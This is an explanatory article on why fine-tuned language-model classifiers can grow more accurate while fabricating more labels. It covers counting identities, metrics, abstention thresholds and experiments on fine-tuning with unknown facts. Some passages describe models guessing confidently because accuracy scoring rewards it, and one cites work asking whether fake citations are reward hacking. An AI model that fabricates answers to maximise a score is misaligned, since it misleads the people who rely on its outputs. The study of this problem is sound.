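# Hallucination in fine-tuned language-model classifiers: how accuracy and fabrication can rise together

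## What a language-model classifier can fabricate, and how it is counted

Text classification means sorting text into categories, such as marking an email as spam or assigning diagnosis codes to a clinical note. A large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how text continues, can do this work. Developers often fine-tune the model first, meaning that they train it further on texts paired with their correct labels. Fine-tuning usually makes the model more accurate, but it can also lead the model to produce more labels that the text does not justify, more labels that do not exist, and more made-up reasons. Researchers call much of this output hallucination, though they disagree about how much of it the term should cover.

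Accuracy and fabrication can rise together in good part because most scores record only some of what a classifier does. A classifier can do more than give a right or wrong label, so one that makes fewer labeling mistakes may still fabricate more.

### From text to label

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To write, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. A program picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

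Fine-tuning adjusts them again. If the input is x and the correct label consists of the tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log p(z₁ | x) − log p(z₂ | x, z₁) − …

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the correct label in turn. Full fine-tuning changes every weight to achieve this. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* sets it out, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and A and B are two thin matrices. For a W of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank (the thin dimension) of 16, A and B hold 32,768 numbers between them, against about a million in W.

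Training fewer weights with LoRA lowers accuracy only a little if the training is done with care. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, fine-tuned small models to judge whether a prompt sent to a chatbot was safe. Full fine-tuning updated 396 million weights, and LoRA trained about 8 million. At the usual learning rates (the size of each training step), full fine-tuning led by two to three percentage points. The lead disappeared on the one model where the same search chose both learning rates.

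There are two common ways to get a label from such a model, and a buyer's message illustrates the difference. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (Kasliwal and Singh, 2026) describes topic classifiers for conversations between eBay buyers and sellers, with a list of 112 permitted topics. In one example, a buyer asks, "Can I pick it up locally?", and the correct label is Pickup-Availability.

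A classification head has one output for each of the 112 topics. The network turns the message into a list of numbers h, and the head computes a score σ(Wᵢᵀh) for each topic i, where Wᵢ holds the weights for that topic and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Every topic that scores above a threshold, typically 0.5, becomes a label. If each text takes exactly one label, the topic with the highest score is chosen instead. The head can mislabel this message as being about refunds, but it cannot produce a topic that is missing from the list, because it has outputs only for the listed topics.

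A generative classifier writes the label as text, one token at a time. It might produce "Pickup", then a hyphen, then "Availability". At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 130,000 tokens in the eBay models. Fine-tuning moves most of that probability onto the 112 permitted strings, but some remains on others. If the model has written "Pickup-" and the most probable next token is "Request", the output is a plausible topic that is not among the permitted labels. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that cannot lead to a permitted label. They can also have the model compute the probability of each permitted label and take the highest, as *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) does.

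A classification head is safer, but Kasliwal and Singh point out that a generative model can take on new topics without a new output layer and can also write an explanation. Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either, at least for simple labels. When Alderete and colleagues replaced a head with a generated verdict on the same underlying model, accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points, which is within the noise of their experiment. The choice of output does change what can go wrong.

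### Kinds of fabrication

An **invalid label** is an output outside the permitted set. The fine-tuned eBay models wrote "shipping-issue" and "shipping-label", neither of which was permitted. The frequency of invalid labels seems to depend heavily on the form of the permitted ones. When the only permitted labels were "safe" and "unsafe", the fine-tuned models of Alderete and colleagues produced invalid labels in fewer than 0.07% of cases.

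Medical codes are much easier to get wrong. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives clinical concepts long numeric identifiers. When the models had to supply the codes from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the catalogue. These were general models working from a prompt, without fine-tuning for the task, so the figures show how common fabrication can be but not how fine-tuning affects it.

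Whether a code is valid also depends on the list it is checked against. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. One of them, 787-2, was a correct LOINC code for the phrase but an invalid label for the task.

An **unsupported label** is on the list, but the input does not justify it. A program that checks labels against the list can catch an off-list label such as "shipping-issue", but not a refund topic assigned to a message about local pickup, because catching that error requires comparing the label with the text. In practice, evaluators compare the label with a reference label, which can also be wrong. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories and judged about 10.5% of its labels to be wrong. When reference labels contain such errors, some labels counted as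 unsupported will be correct. The eBay reference labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, and experts audited samples of them.

A **label for an out-of-scope input** is always unsupported, however sensible it looks, because no available label is correct. Larson and Leach gave four models 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories and let them answer "none of the above". Llama 4 Maverick still assigned one of the 16 categories to more than 90% of the documents with each of three prompts. Qwen 3 32B rejected between 51% and 64%. These models were also not fine-tuned for the task. The experiment did not measure how often they would reject documents that did belong to a category, so a high rejection rate may partly reflect a general tendency to reject.

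A **fabricated explanation** is a reason, quotation or detail that comes with the label and is false or absent from the input. For example, a model might label the pickup question correctly but invent the detail that the buyer lives two streets away. Accuracy does not measure this because the usual scoring program reads only the label. In one of the formats that Alderete and colleagues tested, the model writes its verdict and then a one-sentence reason, and the program takes the label from the first word, so the reason cannot change the verdict or the accuracy score.

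The explanation can also disagree with the label when a classification head supplies the label and the same network writes the text. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that training a model only on classification made its written answers agree less and less with the head's answers, from the start of training. After the eleventh pass through the data, the model could barely write.

### Which of these count as hallucination

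General surveys define hallucination broadly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as content that is fluent and well formed but factually wrong or unsupported by evidence. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes content that contradicts itself. These definitions come from work on summarization, dialogue and question answering, where the model writes freely. Alansari and Luqman note that hallucination is less frequent when the model selects from a few fixed options. That is reasonable if hallucinating means inventing content, but it leaves open what to call a confident wrong choice among the options.

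Born and colleagues count only a code that does not exist as a hallucination, and call a real code attached to the wrong phrase an "alignment error". *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* similarly uses "hallucination" for labels outside the set. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) makes the same distinction in code generation, a related task. It separates ordinary bugs, where a program refers to real things but handles them wrongly, from hallucinations, where it imports a module that does not exist, on the grounds that debugging cannot repair a call to a nonexistent module.

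On the broad view, every wrong output is a hallucination. In *Hybrid-Code v2*, Yu (2025) calls a nonexistent diagnosis code a Type I hallucination and a real code that the patient's record does not support a Type II. *CodeTD* (2026), which is about code generation, treats any program that fails to solve its problem as a hallucination, on the grounds that users care about the failure and not its cause. The theoretical paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the probability that a model's response falls outside the set of valid responses.

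*Hatevolution* (2025), a study of hate-speech classification, uses a third definition of hallucination, which covers any answer that fails to follow the instruction, such as one that merely repeats the prompt. By that measure, 5 of its 14 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, but the count can include replies that are useless yet hardly fabricate anything.

The same output can count as a success or a hallucination, depending on the definition. When Mistral 7B labelled an out-of-scope page "legal_document", a category it had invented, Larson and Leach counted this as a success because the model had correctly rejected the categories it was offered. Mistral 7B invented labels for more than half of the pages it rejected. Born and colleagues would have counted an invented code as a hallucination. Yu's title describes the system's coding as "zero-hallucination", and the system does guarantee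 that every code exists. However, its code-level precision is 88%, so about one in eight assigned codes is wrong, an error that Yu calls a Type II hallucination.

A program can check whether a label meets the narrow definition, but the broad definition is closer to what matters to a patient or a customer, so it seems best to use both. Here, "fabricated labels" means invalid and unsupported labels together, with the two counted separately wherever a source allows it. Many unsupported labels are ordinary mistakes, and "fabricated" is a harsh word for them. They belong in the count because the system gave a label that the input does not support when it could have withheld one.

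### The counting identity

Take a task in which every input has exactly one correct label, and let the system either give one label or withhold it, by answering "unknown" or passing the case to a person. Each input then ends up in one of four piles:

correct + unsupported + invalid + withheld = all inputs

An output with no usable label, such as a repeated prompt, counts as invalid unless it is a clear refusal to answer. The table below uses invented numbers for a classifier run on the same 1,000 inputs before and after fine-tuning.

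| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 620 | 780 |
| Unsupported | 130 | 185 |
| Invalid | 10 | 25 |
| Withheld | 240 | 10 |
| All inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all inputs) | 62% | 78% |
| Fabricated labels (unsupported + invalid) | 140 | 210 |
| Coverage (answered ÷ all inputs) | 76% | 99% |
| Error rate among answered inputs | 18.4% | 21.2% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points and the number of fabricated labels rises by half. Nothing paradoxical has happened. Rearranging the identity gives

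change in fabricated = −(change in correct) − (change in withheld)

and here that is −160 + 230 = 70. Fabricated labels increase whenever the withheld pile shrinks by more than the correct pile grows. The old model kept quiet about 240 inputs and the new one about only 10. In the simplest case every input that the old model answered keeps its old result. The 230 newly answered inputs then yield 160 correct labels and 70 fabricated ones, an error rate of 30% on cases that were presumably the harder ones.

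Whether the new model is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does. Suppose a correct label is worth one unit and a withheld label is worth zero. Fine-tuning has added 160 units of benefit and 70 fabricated labels, so it is an improvement only if each fabricated label does less than about 2.3 units of harm. The harm is probably below that when a shop is sorting messages, but it may well be higher when the label is a diagnosis code that decides a bill or a treatment. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference in harm, because withheld and fabricated labels lower them equally. Training on examples that always carry a label also makes little distinction between the two, which is one reason to expect the fine-tuned model to stop withholding labels.

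At the other extreme is a system that must give every input exactly one permitted label, such as a classification head that always reports its top score. The invalid and withheld piles are empty and the identity shrinks to

correct + unsupported = all inputs

On a fixed set of inputs, each additional correct label now means one fewer unsupported label, so such a classifier cannot become more accurate and also give more wrong labels. If fine-tuning has increased fabrication here, the increase must be in the explanation that comes with the label. Anyone who reports that a classifier of this type became both more accurate and more prone to hallucinate should therefore say where the extra hallucinations are.

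If a generative classifier never withholds an answer but can still write invalid labels, the total number of wrong labels must fall as accuracy rises, but the mix of unsupported and invalid labels can change. For example, a model might go from 95 unsupported and 5 invalid labels to 40 and 20. Hallucination would then have quadrupled under the narrow definition, which counts only invalid labels, but fallen by 40% under the broad one, which counts both.

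The arithmetic also assumes a fixed set of inputs. Most test sets contain only texts that fit one of the categories, while live traffic contains plenty that do not. The right response to these out-of-scope texts is to withhold an answer, so a fair count would separate correct withholding from cases where the classifier should have answered. A classifier that withholds less often can improve on a test set with no out-of-scope texts and still get worse in use, because the inputs are different.

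Tasks with several labels per input loosen the constraint even for a classification head. For example, 100 messages might have 200 correct topics in total. Before fine-tuning, a model assigns 120 topics, of which 100 are right and 20 are wrong. After fine-tuning, it assigns 200, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. The share of correct topics it finds rises from half to three quarters, but the number of wrong topics it assigns more than doubles. In these tasks, leaving a topic unassigned corresponds to withholding an answer.

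### The metrics, and what they hide

**Exact match** is the share of inputs whose output is identical to the reference label, or to the whole set of labels if there are several. When each input has one label, it is the same as accuracy. It gives no credit for near misses. In Born and colleagues' evaluation, Amazon's medical coding service often returned a broader concept than the reference, such as "Adverse reaction" instead of "Adverse reaction to drug", and its score fell sharply when they considered only its first suggestion.

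F1 combines two other measures. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true labels that the system finds. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (assigned labels + true labels)

**Micro-F1** pools the counts over all labels before applying the formula. In the 1,000-input example, it rises from 1,240 ÷ 1,760 = 0.70 to 1,560 ÷ 1,990 = 0.78, because the rise in recall from 62% to 78% outweighs the fall in precision from 82% to 79%. A reader given only the F1 scores would see an improvement and miss the fall in precision.

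**Macro-F1** computes F1 for each label separately and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Kasliwal and Singh prefer it because many of their 112 topics rarely occur. The effect of an invented label on macro-F1 depends on which labels the average includes. If it includes only the permitted topics, "shipping-issue" lowers the recall of the topic the model missed but, unlike a wrong permitted label, does not lower another topic's precision. If the scoring program instead treats each invented label as its own class with an F1 of zero, the penalty can be much larger. The largest eBay model invented 29 distinct labels, and adding 29 zeros to an average over 112 topics would lower a macro-F1 of 0.54 to 0.43.

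The **invalid-label rate** is the share of outputs that are not in the permitted set, and it needs a clear denominator. Kasliwal and Singh give two figures for that same model. It wrote an invented label for 100 of 39,172 test messages, or 0.26%. They also divide its 29 distinct invented labels by the 112 permitted topics and get 25.9%. The two figures describe the same outputs but differ by a factor of about a hundred. Only the first estimates how likely the next message is to get an invented label.

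**Coverage** is the share of inputs for which the system gives a label, right or wrong. Accuracy figures from two systems are hard to compare without knowing their coverage, as the example shows.

The most effective way to hide invalid labels is to drop them before scoring. An evaluator may do this innocently, because the program that extracts labels finds nothing it recognises and skips the case. If the invalid-label rate is h, accuracy on the remaining cases is the overall accuracy divided by 1 − h. Born and colleagues report both figures for a test in which the models received the phrases ready-marked and had only to supply the codes:

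| Model | Invalid codes | Accuracy, all codes | Accuracy, invalid codes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 38.8% | 48.1% |

Dropping the invalid codes raises Sonnet's score most, because Sonnet invented the largest share of them, and the gap between it and Opus narrows from 6.5 points to 4.3. Larson and Leach saw a milder version of this effect with document categories. They first scored unreadable replies as errors, and when they repeated the analysis without those documents, Mistral 7B's score rose by about three points.

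In the 1,000-input example, excluding invalid labels raises the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 78% to 80%, but it also hides the outputs that had more than doubled. Excluding withheld cases as well gives an accuracy of 82.7% before fine-tuning and 80.8% after, so fine-tuning now appears to have made the model worse. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell what it measures.

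Some metrics drop invalid outputs as a side effect of how they are calculated. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, tested whether models could label claims as supported or refuted. They kept every invalid response and counted it as an error in answer accuracy. But SciFact, one of their benchmarks, uses an F1 score that leaves invalid answers out of the submissions. Suppose a system submits 100 answers, 60 of them right, against 100 true ones, for an F1 of 0.60. If 10 of its 40 wrong answers were invalid instead, it would have 90 submissions and its F1 would rise to 0.63.

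Excluding invalid outputs from the score does little harm if their number appears beside it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which asks models to grade blame and responsibility on a four-step scale, excludes the 1.51% of outputs from which its program could not extract a grade. It also lists the share of valid outputs for every model and prompt, because a model that rarely gives a usable answer could otherwise look good on the few it does give.

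## Theory: why accuracy and fabrication can rise together

A classifier that stops withholding labels can become more accurate and fabricate more at the same time. One explanation for why fine-tuning would have this effect is that accuracy gives no credit for withholding a label, so a model built to score well should always guess. Another is that a generative classifier assembles labels from pieces, and valid pieces can combine into a label that does not exist. Neither explanation requires the model to lose knowledge, although fine-tuning may also disturb associations the model had already stored.

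### Why accuracy favours guessing

Suppose a classifier's best label for a text has probability p of being right. Accuracy gives one point for a correct label and nothing for a wrong or withheld one, so answering scores p points on average and is better than withholding whenever p is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that marks answers only right or wrong and gives abstentions no credit. Whatever the test-taker believes, some possible answer has a positive chance of being right. If a message fits exactly one of 112 topics, even a random guess has a 1 in 112 chance of being right. If it fits none of them, a guess scores zero, the same as withholding a label.

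A penalty for wrong labels changes this. Let a wrong label cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering then beats withholding when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So t is the confidence above which answering pays. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A label with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

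Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. The rule also explains the break-even harm in the earlier example of 1,000 inputs. The new answers were correct 69.6% of the time, so the break-even harm is 0.696/0.304, or about 2.3.

To see how much the threshold matters, take an invented classifier that knows exactly how likely each of its labels is to be right:

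| Chance that the best label is right | Inputs | Correct if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the classifier answers only the items in the top row and gets 38% accuracy with 20 wrong labels. With a threshold of zero, it answers everything and gets 68% accuracy with 320 wrong labels. Its knowledge is the same in both cases. If a correct label earns one point, a wrong label loses three, and an abstention scores zero, the cautious policy scores 320 and the guessing policy scores −280.

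The best-known real example comes from question answering. The OpenAI page announcing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so this comparison alone cannot show how much guessing contributes to these differences.

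In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, then ran them again with a prompt telling them that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should never abstain.

| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's 2025 page | 22% | 26% | 52% |
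| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 page | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, 2026 run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction made GPT-5-mini more accurate than o4-mini, but it also almost quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers. The model answered about 62 more of every 100 questions, but only about six more correctly. A change in willingness to answer can therefore raise accuracy and fabrication together, without retraining. However, the experiment used a prompt on a question-answering task, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning a classifier has the same effect.

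A developer who fine-tunes several versions of a classifier and keeps the most accurate will tend to keep one that always answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which each of four leading models answered twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard for all four.

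The threshold rule describes what a score-maximising test-taker should do, but real models follow it poorly. The four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering. Moon tested 12 versions of smaller open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one point. The models seem to have reacted to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. Even when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was right, the threshold barely affected whether they answered.

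*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as contributors to hallucination, but do not separate their effects experimentally.

### Training on labels alone

The obvious objection is that fine-tuning does not usually maximise accuracy. It minimises the loss given earlier, known as cross-entropy, which punishes bluffing. Suppose that among messages that look alike to the model, 60% are about refunds and 40% about shipping. If the model gives refunds a probability q, its average loss is

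−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is about 0.67, and rises to about 1.85 at q = 0.99, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Kalai and his co-authors rely on this property when they argue that models are well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They reproduce charts for GPT-4 in which confidence on multiple-choice questions matches accuracy before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matches it less well afterwards.

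The objection is right that cross-entropy does not reward guessing as such, but if every training example carries a topic label, training still removes the alternative to guessing. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives one of these ambiguous messages a probability of 0.40 for "unknown", 0.36 for refunds and 0.24 for shipping, so its most probable output is "unknown". Since "unknown" is never the correct answer in training, any probability on it raises the loss. Moving that probability to the two topics in proportion gives 0.60 and 0.40, and the loss falls by 0.51 whichever topic is correct. The program now prints the refund label, which is right 60% of the time and wrong 40%.

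The result is the same as answering with a threshold of zero, but the cause and remedy are different. The 0.60 still reflects the model's uncertainty, so a developer can use it by setting a threshold outside the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats learning an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations. Ordinary fine-tuning may produce an informative, calibrated score, but a program that always prints the top label applies no threshold. With a generative classifier, someone also has to turn the probabilities of token sequences into a confidence for each category, as *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) explains.

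Training also doesn't guarantee good calibration. The 0.60 is optimal on average over many similar messages, but each message in a training set usually has one fixed label. The loss on a single message is lowest when the model gives its label a probability of 1, so a model that passes over a small training set many times may learn to be certain. If the training set has no out-of-scope inputs, the loss also doesn't directly constrain what the model does with them. The model could be well calibrated on ordinary messages and still assign a weather report a refund label with 99% probability.

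Developers can build the threshold rule into training instead. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives rewards by averaging the penalty t/(1 − t) over many thresholds. In the simplest case, the model states a confidence c and earns c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, its average reward is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which is greatest when c equals p. For a label with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns about 0.23 on average and stating 0.9 loses about 0.02. Overconfidence therefore lowers the average reward, which scoring by accuracy alone does not ensure.

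### Generating an answer and checking one

Pressure to answer explains why a model gives a label when in doubt, but the doubt must come from somewhere. The other half of the work by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang traces it to a link between writing answers and checking them. Any language model can serve as a checker. Let E be the number of possible wrong responses, and have the checker accept a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then test it on a mixture in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Their theorem is

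generation error ≥ 2 × checking error − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses the checker accepts and those responses' share of the training distribution. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the authors expect the model to make more mistakes when it contains errors.

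For each person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the checker is wrong 30% of the time, the bound implies that a well-calibrated model must answer wrongly at least 0.60 − 0.005, or about 59%, of the time. The checker will do badly on birthdays that the training text rarely mentions, because no pattern links a person to a date. In an idealised version, if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove this minimum error rate.

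Numeric medical codes are like birthdays, because a phrase in a patient's record gives little clue to the digits of its code. The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect errors when a model supplies codes from memory, but not when it chooses from a small set of labels. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", there is one wrong response for each valid one. The checker then rejects everything and is wrong half the time, and the bound is zero or below.

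Kalai and his co-authors prove a separate result for multiple choice, the case closest to ordinary classification. With C options, one correct answer and no abstention, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest checking error that any model of the same family could achieve. The multiplier is 1 for two options and about 1.98 for 112. This puts a lower bound on the total number of wrong labels, but when the model must always choose an option, that number still falls as accuracy rises.

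These bounds do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The bounds also don't cover mistakes that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied such mistakes in forced choices between two similar scientists, where a description fitted both until a final fact ruled one out. On 2,925 questions, eight model configurations were wrong between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time when given only the two names as options. Many of the errors remained even when the model could answer the relevant factual questions separately.

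Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations in the training text. For example, relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein that a model may choose him when asked for a physicist who "did not formulate" the theory. Their derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The errors are still relevant because a reward for answering over abstaining cannot explain them when the model must choose between two answers. A classifier might similarly prefer a common label even when a phrase in the text rules it out.

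### How valid pieces make an invalid label

Unlike a classification head, a generative classifier can produce a label that isn't permitted. Suppose it has written "shipping" and gives the ending "issue" a probability of 0.4, "delay" 0.3 and "cost" 0.3, but only "shipping-delay" and "shipping-cost" are permitted labels. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, writes "shipping-issue", even though 60% of the probability is on permitted endings. Sampling from these probabilities would produce the invalid label 40% of the time.

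The 0.4 could come from other labels. If the list includes "item-issue" and "payment-issue", the model has learned that "issue" often ends a label, and it may use that ending to form labels that aren't on the list. The fine-tuned eBay models invented "shipping-issue", for example. Their invented labels were rare, and Kasliwal and Singh describe most of them as plausible combinations of known concepts and modifiers.

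*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an older example of the same failure. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after either opening, and does the same for "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Both endings are good English, but the previous two words don't indicate which one fits. Modern models use far more of the preceding text, so they do not have this limitation, but they can still learn too little about which pieces go together.

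Combining pieces is often useful. The classifier in *Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models* (2022) correctly produced more than 400 product categories that it had not seen as training labels. In 89% of the cases the researchers reviewed, it copied a phrase from the product description or made it plural. In the rest, it composed a name, such as "Wine Glasses" or "Baby Food", from information across the text. These new categories are successes when the list of labels is open, but a program with a closed list would have to reject them.

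Writing a label in pieces can also produce the wrong permitted label. If "refund-request" has a probability of 0.4 and "shipping-delay" and "shipping-cost" have 0.3 each, the first piece shared by the two shipping labels has a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore starts with "shipping" and ends with a label less probable than "refund-request". *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) uses a shortcut with a related limitation. It judges a label by its first token, which works only when no two labels share that token, so labels with a common beginning need a separate method.

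The objection to the composition argument is that fine-tuning should fix the problem. Every training example raises the probability of a permitted ending and lowers that of the others. In the shipping example, "issue" is the most likely ending only while its probability is above one third, assuming the other two remain equally likely. Once training has cut it to 0.2, the other two have 0.4 each and the output is valid. The objection is good, and probably decisive when the label set is small and there are plenty of examples.

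A model is more likely to write an invalid label when the list has many similar labels, because the permitted endings split the probability between them. If ten permitted endings have a probability of 0.09 each, an invalid ending at 0.10 is still the most likely one. The model also has few chances to learn the permitted endings of rare labels. The number of invalid labels can rise even as the share of labels that are invalid falls, if the model labels more inputs. Suppose it labels 300 of 1,000 inputs before fine-tuning and 4% of those labels are invalid, for a total of 12. If it labels all 1,000 afterwards and 2% are invalid, the total is 20.

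### What the experiments should find

If wrong labels increase because the fine-tuned model withholds fewer labels, the additional errors should come from inputs that the original model left unlabelled. A researcher can test this by comparing the two versions on the same number of inputs, using each version's most confident labels. The fine-tuned version should then make no more mistakes than the original. Adding training examples marked "unknown", or penalizing wrong labels, should also make the model withhold some labels again. If the fine-tuned version makes more mistakes even when both label the same number of inputs, there must be another cause, perhaps lost knowledge or damaged confidence estimates.

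The composition argument applies only to generative classifiers. It predicts that invented labels will mostly recombine pieces of permitted ones, and that they will be most common where labels are long, rare or similar to one another. The share of written labels that are invented should fall as the model sees more examples of the list. It would count against the argument if invented labels shared nothing with the permitted ones, or if they were just as common when every permitted label is a single token.

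Hu and colleagues' account predicts that errors will tend towards frequent labels, even when the text contains a decisive clue and the model cannot withhold an answer.

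## Controlled experiments on training with facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can also make a model give more wrong answers by causing **factual forgetting**, the loss of facts that the model could state correctly before. Researchers study it by training models to answer short questions from memory and varying how many of the training answers are new to the model. These experiments apply to some classifiers much more than to others.

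The main experiments count a hallucination whenever a fine-tuned model gets a question wrong that the original model got right. If the test includes only questions the original model got right, each hallucination lowers accuracy. On a broader set of questions, accuracy and hallucination can both rise if the model gains more right answers than it loses. Both can also rise when accuracy is measured on one set and hallucination on another, if the model gets better at the task in its training data and worse at facts outside it.

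### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first tested what PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, already knew. They asked it simple questions built from an online database, such as "Where is Paris located?", using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Two intermediate categories covered the rest. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

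They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, changing the share of unknown facts but not the total. The model learned the unknown answers more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model could reproduce every training answer, the unknown examples had lowered its accuracy on new questions a lot.

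The relationship was close to a straight line. Let K and U be the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. The best fit, in percentage points, was

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. This drop is small partly because the average includes many questions that the model could never answer. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. With only highly known facts in training, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

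The harm also extended to kinds of question absent from the training data, though there the coefficient on U was −3.0. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without knowledge. But losing knowledge would also lower the accuracy score, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

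A later study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), found that the damage began much sooner. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on invented biographies of 64,000 people, so they knew which facts it had seen. When the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident in these predictions than in facts it had learned, so a confidence threshold could catch some of the errors.

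When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the amount of knowledge lost by the end of training but did not prevent the early drop. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen in training but knew poorly did not cause a collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

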